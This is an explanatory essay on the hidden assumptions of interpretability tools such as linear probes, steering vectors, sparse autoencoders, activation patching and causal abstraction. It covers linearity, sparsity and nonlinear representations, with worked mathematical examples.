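# The assumptions interpretability tools make about the models they study

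## What do interpretability tools do, and what counts as an assumption about the model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what goes on inside a neural network. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will do. Testing from the outside shows what a model outputs on the inputs somebody thought to try, which is not enough for some purposes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention finding an intent that the outputs hide and verifying that a model lacks some capability. Behavioural tests cannot verify that a capability is missing because they can only confirm that one is there.

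Interpretability tools reduce the many numbers inside a network to a short statement, such as "this direction encodes refusal" or "these ten components do the task". A tool's assumptions about the model are the ways the network must be organised for that statement to hold.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the models studied with these tools are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

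Every layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads work in parallel and move information between token positions, so the activation at the word "it" can carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

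Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the activation they receive. They add to it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs, and a lot of interpretability work starts from that fact. (The sum is slightly idealised. It leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues treat as approximately linear for any fixed input.)

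Many neurons do not stand for a single concept, although researchers had hoped that each would. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore began to talk about features, which are properties of the input that the model is supposed to represent internally, whether or not any single neuron matches them. There is still no settled definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, while Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. These definitions could cover different things, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that a satisfying formal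 definition is elusive.

### What the tools take in and what they return

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from the model's activations. The researcher collects labeled inputs (past or present tense, say), records the activation each input produces at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. The researcher gets an accuracy figure and a set of weights, and the weights define a direction in activation space.

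Researchers use a steering vector to change a model's behaviour. They usually compute it by subtracting the model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average activation on another. They then add the vector, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model runs. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers, and used the difference in activations to make the model more or less likely to refuse.

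Probes and steering vectors both need somebody to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It takes a large pile of unlabelled activations and returns a dictionary, a list of vectors that is usually much longer than the number of dimensions, such that adding up a few of them roughly rebuilds any given activation. With x for the activation, and in nearly the notation of Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, the SAE is:

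z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The encoder, g(Wx + b), turns the activation into a code z with one number for each dictionary vector. W and b are learned weights, and g is a nonlinear function that leaves most of the code at zero. A common choice for g is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, so Dz is a weighted sum of them. Most versions also add a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty R(z) on codes that are too active, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. R is often the sum of the absolute values in z, known as the L1 penalty. Training could lower this penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every number in z and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate, so researchers typically hold those vectors to length one. A variant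 called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

Each entry of z is a latent, and L0 is the number of latents active on one input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A person or another model, rather than the SAE, proposes such a label after looking at the text that activates the latent most strongly. The latent may still not match a feature of the model, so it helps to distinguish between the two terms.

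A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, through sparse latents, rather than to reconstruct a single activation. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation. Researchers can put transcoders in place of a model's MLPs and trace how latents in one layer feed latents in later ones.

Activation patching tests how a part of the network affects its output. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then runs the France prompt again with one attention head's activation replaced by its activation from the Italy prompt. If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" drops sharply, that head matters to the answer on these prompts. The researcher repeats the swap for many heads and MLPs, ranks them by their effect, and uses the ranking to assemble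 a circuit, a small set of connected parts that is supposed to produce the behaviour.

Causal abstraction starts from a guess about the whole algorithm a network uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the guess is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The researcher picks some activations as the place where a + b is stored, runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, and copies those activations from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network if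 this accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. The intermediate sum does not have to be in any particular neuron, because the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows the researcher to translate the activations into new coordinates before swapping. The function that links activations to the algorithm's variables is called the alignment map.

### Claims about the model, claims about the data, and convenience

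Any method that learns from data needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some answers over others before it sees the data. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) distinguishes biases that express assumptions about the process that generated the data from those that express assumptions about the space of solutions. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) gives a simple example of each. Fitting a line by least squares reflects the assumption that the data are a line plus Gaussian noise, and an L1 penalty favours solutions in which most of the numbers are zero.

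More data does not correct a wrong bias. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that follow y = x². If the values of x are spread evenly on both sides of zero, the best-fitting line is flat, and an analyst who trusts it will conclude that y is unrelated to x, even though x determines y completely.

But a researcher can use a line without believing that the model contains one. People easily confuse three kinds of statement here, so it helps to separate them.

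"Concepts are directions" is a claim about the model, and finding a concept stored in some other way inside a network would refute it. "Concepts occur independently of one another" is a claim about the data, and text alone can refute it, since a passage that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France. Fitting a line because it takes little compute is a choice of convenience. That choice can be sensible or wasteful but not true or false, and it doesn't by itself imply anything about networks.

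Claims about the model and claims about the data can constrain each other. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that anyone who holds that concepts are directions a researcher can manipulate independently is implicitly claiming that the data factorise into properties that vary independently. This argument is stronger against the claim that the directions can be manipulated independently than against the claim that concepts are directions, since a model could have one direction for Paris and another for France and activate them together most of the time.

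In practice, the three kinds of statement can be hard to separate. The SAE's penalty term, λR(z), can stand for all of them without any change to the equation. It can express a claim about the model, that few features are active on any one token, or a claim about the data, that any given concept is rare in text. The particular form of the penalty is a convenience. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the slope of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training, and researchers use the L1 penalty instead.

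A method chosen for convenience can lead to a claim about the model. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of the statements it reads. The team records activations at layer 20 for 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements. It then fits a linear probe, because a linear probe trains in seconds and is less able than a bigger classifier to find patterns in noise. The probe classifies 94% of held-out statements correctly, and the team writes that the model represents truth as a direction in layer 20.

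The experiment did not test whether the model represents truth "as a direction", because a linear probe returns a direction whatever shape the activations have. The 94% result shows that a flat boundary puts most of these true statements on one side and most of these false ones on the other. That would happen if the model stored truth along a line, but also if the statements lay along a curve whose ends fell on opposite sides of the boundary, or if the probe had picked up something that correlates with truth in this collection, such as familiar wording. Even "represents" is a little too strong, since Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read.

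If the linear probe scored badly, the team would be tempted to make a worse mistake. Suppose the activations for true statements sit in the middle of some axis and those for false statements sit at both ends. Distance from the middle separates the two groups, but no single cut does, so the probe does badly. The team then reports that layer 20 does not represent truth, when they have only shown that a linear probe, which they chose to save effort, couldn't find it.

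In a cautious write-up, the team would claim only that a linear classifier separates these statements at layer 20. To claim that the model represents truth as a direction, it needs a test that could have given evidence against that idea. The team could compare the linear probe with a nonlinear one, or add the direction to the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Successful steering would show that the direction influences behaviour, but not that it is the model's only or complete representation of truth. Barez and colleagues give the same caution about the refusal direction.

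### Six assumptions

The claims about the model that matter most for current tools come down to six.

- Linearity: the model represents concepts as directions in activation space (all concepts on the strong form of the hypothesis, some on the weak form).
- Superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.
- Sparsity: only a few of the model's features are active on any one input.
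- Basis alignment: there is a right set of axes for describing the model, and the axes that the tool uses, whether neurons or dictionary vectors, match it.
- Temporal consistency: a researcher can interpret each token's activation separately, and a feature means the same thing wherever in the text it turns up.
- Locality: a few separable parts of the network compute a given behaviour.

Some of these assumptions depend on others. Superposition, as Templeton and colleagues state it, assumes linearity and adds that high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many almost-perpendicular directions. Sharkey and colleagues add sparsity, the condition that each feature is only rarely active. The usual case for SAEs therefore needs linearity, superposition and sparsity. Patching a whole attention head needs none of these, but it does need locality. In particular, the swap must not activate a dormant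 parallel route through the network. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list this condition among those that published papers tend to leave unstated.

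## How does an assumption enter a tool without being stated?

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder without having a view on how often concepts occur or which ones occur together. But the loss function includes assumptions about both, and making them explicit takes a short derivation.

### The prior inside the loss

The derivation, which Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, set out in full, starts from a story about where activations come from. Suppose the model makes each activation by adding up a few dictionary vectors, with a little random noise on top:

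x = Dz + noise

If the noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in every coordinate, an activation far from Dz is less probable than one close to it (∝ means "is proportional to"):

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose also that some codes are more probable than others before anyone looks at x, and that the probability drops as the penalty R(z) grows:

p(z) ∝ exp(−τR(z))

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. For a given dictionary, then, the most probable code is the one that minimises

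‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + τR(z)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²τ. On this reading, the squared error is the likelihood term, which measures how well a code accounts for the activation, and the penalty is the prior term, which measures how plausible the code was before seeing the activation.

A researcher can work out the prior behind an SAE's sparsity penalty from the penalty itself, as Lubana and colleagues do for four kinds of SAE. The L1 penalty corresponds to a prior in which every latent is drawn independently from the same Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. (A ReLU code uses only the positive side.) Independence means that a latent for Paris is no more likely to be active when a latent for France is active.

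A TopK SAE has no penalty, but its hard limit also acts as a prior. Exactly k latents are active on every token, and every set of k latents is equally probable, whether or not their concepts are related. Two variants let the number of active latents differ from token to token. JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, with a penalty on L0. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average per token. In both, all sets of the same size are still equally probable.

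The usual case for SAEs, which rests on linearity, superposition and sparsity, does not require concepts to be independent. Independence comes in through the arithmetic, because the penalty is a sum over latents, and the exponential of a sum is a product of separate probabilities. (The loss also adds up over tokens, so the same step makes the codes of different tokens independent.)

Researchers can also start with a prior and derive a loss from it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) starts from a model of text in which each topic contributes a random number of times, each time with a random strength. A topic's total contribution is therefore often exactly zero and otherwise positive, which is a more believable picture of a concept than a Laplace distribution. But finding the most probable code under this prior would take too much computation, because it requires a search through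 combinations of active topics. An SAE with a fixed k replaces the prior with a more convenient assumption, that the number of active topics is a constant the researcher sets in advance.

A false prior doesn't necessarily do harm, though. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) argued this in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, when cosmologists disputed the use of L1 penalties to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Critics objected that an L1 penalty assumes Laplace-distributed coefficients, while under the standard theory they are Gaussian. Starck and colleagues answered that the most probable solutions under a prior don't generally follow that prior's distribution, and that the same penalised fit can also be the average solution under a quite different prior.

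Their best example is compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If only a few entries are nonzero, minimising an L1 penalty can recover the signal exactly. It can do so even though the corresponding Laplace prior describes such a signal very badly, since a draw from a Laplace distribution is practically never exactly zero.

This means we can't conclude that an SAE's results are wrong just because its penalty implies a Laplace prior. But it doesn't show that the results are right either. In compressed sensing, the researcher knows the matrix that produced the measurements, and exact recovery depends on that matrix having suitable properties. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same activations it decomposes. If several dictionaries reconstruct those activations about equally well, the penalty helps determine which one training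 produces. The Bayesian reading is therefore useful for listing assumptions that might cause errors, but finding out whether a given false assumption spoils the result takes an experiment.

### What shape of concept an encoder can single out

The derivation also leaves out how an SAE computes its code. It solves for the best possible code, whereas an SAE computes one in a single pass through one layer, and the result may be worse than the best. This saves an enormous amount of computation, but the form of the encoder then limits what each latent can respond to. Hindupur and colleagues worked out what those limits imply about the concepts.

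They begin with the nonlinear function g. Write v for the numbers that go into it, so v = Wx + b. For most common SAEs, g returns the point closest to v within some permitted set S:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries, and for TopK, only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU is the sum of two functions built from such projections. If v is (3, −1, 2, 0.5), ReLU gives (3, 0, 2, 0.5), TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 gives (3, 0, 2, 0).

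A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where the latent is active. For a ReLU latent with weights w and bias b, this is the region where w·x + b is above zero. That region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but leaves it flat.

TopK instead activates the k latents with the highest scores, so a latent's boundaries lie where its score ties with another's. Without a bias, doubling the activation x doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. A latent's receptive field is therefore a set of wedges that meet at the origin (in practice, at a learned offset), and whether the latent is active depends on the angle of x, not its length.

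A researcher who wants each latent to be monosemantic, meaning active on one concept and nothing else, must assume that each concept fills a region that a latent's receptive field can match. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a flat boundary must separate each concept from all the others (linear separability). For TopK, each concept needs its own range of angles. Since k latents have to reconstruct every input, all concepts should also need roughly the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality because somebody who knew how a model arranges its concepts could also design an encoder to suit them.

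Linear separability is a stronger assumption than the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a model encodes mild and severe danger along the same direction, with severe danger further out. Both are "directions", but every half-space that contains mild danger and excludes harmless text also contains severe danger, so no single ReLU latent can represent mild danger alone.

### Two experiments with known concepts

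To test whether the mismatch matters, Hindupur and colleagues generated data for which they knew the right answer. The first dataset has six round clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters are 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. A straight line can easily separate a far cluster from all the others. No straight line can do this for a near cluster, because it sits between two far ones and slightly closer to the origin than the line joining them.

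They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of points activating the latent that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that activate it). A perfect latent scores 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one, at any sparsity level. A half-plane that contains the near cluster and both its far neighbours has full recall and a precision of one third, so it scores 0.5. A boundary tilted to let in only one neighbour would score about 0.67. Training therefore missed a better half-plane, but no half-plane could have come close to 1.

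TopK did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster, although its best latent picked out the far cluster quite well. This is puzzling because the six clusters point in six different directions, which should suit TopK. The settings may partly explain the result. Hindupur and colleagues tried values of k from 4 to 64 on two-dimensional data and found that TopK could reconstruct everything by using two latents as perpendicular axes, which gives a very low error but ignores the clusters. The experiment is good evidence about ReLU but weaker evidence about TopK.

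The second dataset tests the assumption of equal dimensionality. Its five clusters sit in a 128-dimensional space and spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, with the same total variance in each cluster. TopK always uses k latents, so it used the same number for all five. Its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so k = 8 was enough for the smallest cluster but far too small for the largest. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the larger clusters and kept their error below 20% almost everywhere.

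The rule that k must exceed the dimension is probably only approximate. The values of k were powers of two, so the test on the largest cluster tried 64 and 128 but nothing in between. About 101 perpendicular directions would already capture 80% of the variance of a cluster that spreads evenly over 126 dimensions. Still, a single k can't suit clusters this different without wasting latents on some or losing information about others.

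### An SAE built to fit, and what it assumes

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE that could handle both datasets. In SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, every latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from x to each prototype, where an ordinary encoder would take a weighted sum, and then computes

z = sparsemax(−βd)

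where d is the list of squared distances and β is a learned scale. Sparsemax is another projection. It returns the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. With β = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0), so the two nearby prototypes share the activation and the distant one gets nothing. If all three were equally close, all three would be active. The number of active latents can thus adapt to the input, and each latent responds only to a neighbourhood of its prototype.

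SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the near and the far clusters. On the five clusters of different dimension, with one choice of settings, the number of active latents matched each cluster's dimension almost perfectly.

SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. The toy experiments favored SpaDE because they used round clusters, which satisfy this assumption by construction. A concept that varies in strength along a long line would suit SpaDE less well, because SpaDE might cover the line with several prototypes, each active on one stretch. Even on the clusters, SpaDE sometimes split one concept into two. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of designing an encoder for data with known properties, and do not claim that it is the best SAE in general.

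Similar differences appeared in trained networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar modelled on English, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE's best latents had the highest F1 scores for all ten object classes. But the concepts in all these tests exclude each other, since each word in the grammar has one part of speech and each picture belongs to one class. Concepts in ordinary text can overlap. For example, a sentence can be about Paris, sarcastic and in French at once.

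### One latent, one label

The failure of ReLU on the near clusters also depends on requiring a single latent to identify the concept alone. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a researcher counts a concept as present only if several latents are active together. Each ReLU latent is still active on a half-space, but the overlap of several half-spaces can bound a concept on different sides.

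They prove exact conditions in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. One ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't meet the hull of everything else. For a group of latents, it is enough that nothing else lies inside the concept's own hull. A cluster with neighbours on several sides fails the first condition and passes the second. A ring-shaped concept with another concept in the middle fails both, and no number of ReLU latents will isolate it. (These theorems concern what suitable weights could do, and training may not find such weights.)

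In their experiments on similar two-dimensional data, the F1 of a ReLU SAE on a surrounded concept rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. For TopK, it rose from 0.441 with one to 0.958 with three. For 13 of the 15 labelled categories they tested in real images and reviews, the best ReLU score needed more than one latent. So the assumption of linear separability comes less from the ReLU encoder than from labelling its latents one at a time. The information about the near cluster was spread over several latents, each of which seemed to mix several concepts.

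An assumption can enter a tool unstated when researchers use one word for two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Anyone who uses one word for both can write "we found the sentiment feature" and assume, without noticing, that one vehicle carries that content and nothing else.

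### Conditions behind a causal claim

Activation patching has no penalty term or encoder, so its assumptions enter when the researcher draws a conclusion from the result. Suppose the researcher swaps one head's activation and measures a change in the model's answer. To conclude that this head normally produces the answer, the researcher needs further conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. Lin and Liu list three for patching: there is no dormant parallel route, the parts under study account for all the causal routes, and the score captures the behaviour the researcher cares about. A large effect does not test any of these conditions.

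Economists who claim a causal effect usually have to state their identification assumptions at the start, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing to see whether researchers already do this. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four made no explicit statement. Five papers used a good score on some metric to support a causal claim, without separately explaining why the metric would establish it. Only two clearly distinguished the metric score from the causal claim, and both were about the failings of existing methods.

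This evidence is limited. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so we can infer little from the counts about the field as a whole, and only one person coded them. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. But they worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract would hardly ever mention such a section even if the paper had one. The two coders also agreed on how much a paper disclosed only 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu see this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, though unclear coding rules would produce the same disagreement. The evidence supports only the modest finding that ten prominent papers did not collect their assumptions in one place.

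Whether a paper counts as stating its assumptions also depends on which assumptions the coders were looking for. Lin and Liu put *Scaling Monosemanticity* among the papers with no explicit statement, yet Templeton and colleagues present linearity and superposition as hypotheses in that paper. Both descriptions can be right, because neither hypothesis guarantees that the dictionary vectors are the units the model uses, and a causal claim about a single latent needs that guarantee.

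### Which tools need which assumptions

The table below makes the same distinction. "Stated" means that published accounts of the tool present the assumption as a hypothesis. "Implied" means that the usual conclusions from the tool depend on the assumption, whether or not a particular paper mentions it. The locality entries for patching and probing, and the basis entries for SAEs and causal abstraction, draw on Lin and Liu's lists. The remaining entries outside the SAE row are inferences from how the tools work. Some SAE designs also assume separation by a flat boundary, by angle or by distance, in addition to the six assumptions.

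| Tool | Linearity | Superposition | Sparsity | Basis alignment | Temporal consistency | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Implied | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Implied | Implied if the researcher also ablates what the probe finds |
| Steering vector | Implied (weak form) | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Implied if the same vector goes in at every token | Not needed |
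| SAE | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied | Implied | Not needed |
| Transcoder | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied when tracing circuits |
| Patching a whole head or MLP | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Implied |
| Causal abstraction | Implied if the alignment map is linear | Not needed | Not needed | Implied | Not needed | Implied |

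## Are concepts directions in activation space?

Probes, steering vectors, SAEs and transcoders all rely on linearity in some form, and researchers usually justify it by citing the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. But researchers don't all mean the same thing by it, and evidence for one version may not support another.

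### All features, or some

The claim that neural networks represent features as directions has a strong form, which covers every feature a network uses, and a weak form, which covers only some. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, drew this distinction in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). Smith thinks that considerable evidence supports the weak form and that the strong form is much more speculative, because finding many linear features doesn't show that there are no other kinds.

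*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the strong form as an equation:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, the columns of A are the directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present, with at most K entries above zero. The equation has no remainder, so the directions must account for the whole activation. SAEs can be useful even if the equation doesn't hold exactly. Their reconstructions are imperfect, and the part they miss could include whatever the model doesn't store as directions.

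The strong form matters most for one plan in AI safety, listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. If the model stores some concepts as something other than directions, the list will be incomplete however long it gets. Smith also raises a worry from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess program might move its knights correctly because many small heuristics add up to legal moves, though no part of the program represents the rule. A list of its features would then omit the rule, even if every feature was a direction.

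The problem with the weak form is that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying it wasn't one of the "some" features. Evidence for the weak form also transfers poorly. New models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied, and results depend on the dataset. GloVe, an early method for turning words into vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("a is to b as c is to what?") and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

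Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to make claims about one feature at a time. The researcher names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset, and says how much error is tolerable. The model represents the feature linearly at that place if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average error of (W · activation + b) as a prediction of the feature ≤ ε

on that dataset. A claim of this kind can turn out false. If it is true, it establishes that a representation has formed, in the sense that a linear readout can recover the feature. Whether the rest of the network uses that representation is a separate claim, and to support it the researcher has to change the representation and observe the matching change in the output.

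### Reading a concept and changing it

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that researchers were using "linear" in three senses. They studied concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female.

- On the subspace form, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen".
- On the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept, for example whether a text is in English or French.
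- On the intervention form, adding a fixed vector changes the concept, so that after "He is the" the model shifts from "king" to "queen".

A concept can be perfectly linear and still have one direction for reading and another for changing. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and equals

c · (1, 0) + n · (1, 1)

where c is the concept and n is something unrelated. Adding (1, 0) raises c and leaves n alone, so (1, 0) is the right steering vector. A probe for c has to ignore n, so its weights must be perpendicular to (1, 1), which gives (1, −1). These directions are 45 degrees apart. A team that steered with the probe's weights would raise c by 2 and also lower n by 1.

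Park and colleagues prove that the three forms agree if one measures angles with a particular inner product, so the disagreement is partly about the choice of axes. In practice, researchers have to keep track of which direction they have found. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes the probe's direction from the direction that changes the robot's actions in OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot. It reports a linear steering direction for each of seven quantities, including four distances that depend nonlinearly on object positions.

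### Othello

One of the best-known pieces of evidence for linearity comes from OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict moves from records of Othello games. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose results Lee and colleagues review, trained linear probes on the model. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time when classifying stones as black or white, but reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

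A little arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let m be +1 if a stone is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = m × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A weighted sum of m and t can't compute their product. So a linear probe can fail on colour even if the model stores both m and t as directions, and even though anyone who knew both numbers could work out the colour exactly.

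If Nanda and colleagues had tested only black against white, the result would have looked like a counterexample to linearity, which is a good reason for Lee and colleagues' rule that a claim must specify its feature. But the episode could also encourage researchers to keep redefining a feature until some version is linear, in which case they would never find a counterexample. The Othello redefinition is more convincing because there is also evidence that the model uses the probes' directions. Adding or subtracting them changed which moves the model predicted, as Braun (2025) recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

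### Steering and the last layer

Successful steering of language models supports the intervention form. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Claude 3 Sonnet began producing text related to the bridge. Other researchers have steered sentiment, refusal, sycophancy and political perspective. Each result concerns a particular feature in a particular model, so they support the weak form but provide little evidence about the strong one.

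There is also a theoretical argument, and it is easy to follow. At the end of a transformer, the model scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token, here called u. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It follows that

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = activation · (u_queen − u_king)

The model's preference between any two tokens is therefore a linear function of the final activation, regardless of what happened in earlier layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) builds a fuller theory on this kind of model. It calls a concept linear if flipping it moves the representation along the same direction whatever values the other concepts take. It finds that such representations can emerge regardless of how the concepts depend on one another.

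The derivation works only if the token scores come directly after the activation, so it covers only the last layer. Researchers mostly probe and steer in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a test of six behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, in which linear methods worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. But the nonlinear representations in their survey turned up most often in the last layer. This mismatch has no settled explanation, and until it has one, the derivation is a poor justification for using a linear probe at layer 15.

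However, the nonlinear findings don't contradict the theory, because softmax only requires that a dot product can give the right token a higher score, and several curved arrangements allow that.

### Seven days on a circle

Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1 and the other days are evenly spaced in order, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate along the Monday axis, cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62, so this direction alone can't be used to distinguish them. The same is true of Wednesday and Saturday (both −0.22) and of Thursday and Friday (both −0.90).

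Tilting the axis breaks the ties but doesn't restore the order of the week. With a tilt of 10 degrees towards Tuesday, the readings from highest to lowest are Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. A second axis at right angles to the original one solves the problem, since Tuesday reads 0.78 on it and Sunday −0.78.

Steering can fail too. Suppose a researcher subtracts Monday from Tuesday to get a "one day later" vector, (−0.38, 0.78), and adds it to Thursday. The result is well outside the circle, and its angle is still closest to Thursday's, slightly on the Wednesday side. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't produce.

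A linear probe may not reveal any of this. Only Monday scores above 0.8 on the Monday axis, so a probe for Monday would classify every day correctly, as would probes for the other six days. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) uses this point to defend linearity, arguing that each day is a linearly separable point even if the days form a curve.

Whether "day of the week" is linear depends on how the researcher codes the feature. If it is one of seven labels, a seven-way linear probe makes no mistakes on this circle. If it is a number from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), the best linear readout captures only about two thirds of the variance. Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample to linearity, yet with seven labels it would pass their own test for whether a linear representation has formed. The test isn't flawed, since it requires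 the researcher to specify the labels and the measure of error. But the claim that "the days are not linear" leaves out both, so it is too vague to be true or false.

### Curves that fit in a flat space, and one that doesn't

The circle of days refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. It is compatible with a weaker claim, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call the multi-dimensional linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of features, each with its own flat subspace of one or more dimensions. The days need a plane, and the hypothesis allows them to lie on any curve within it.

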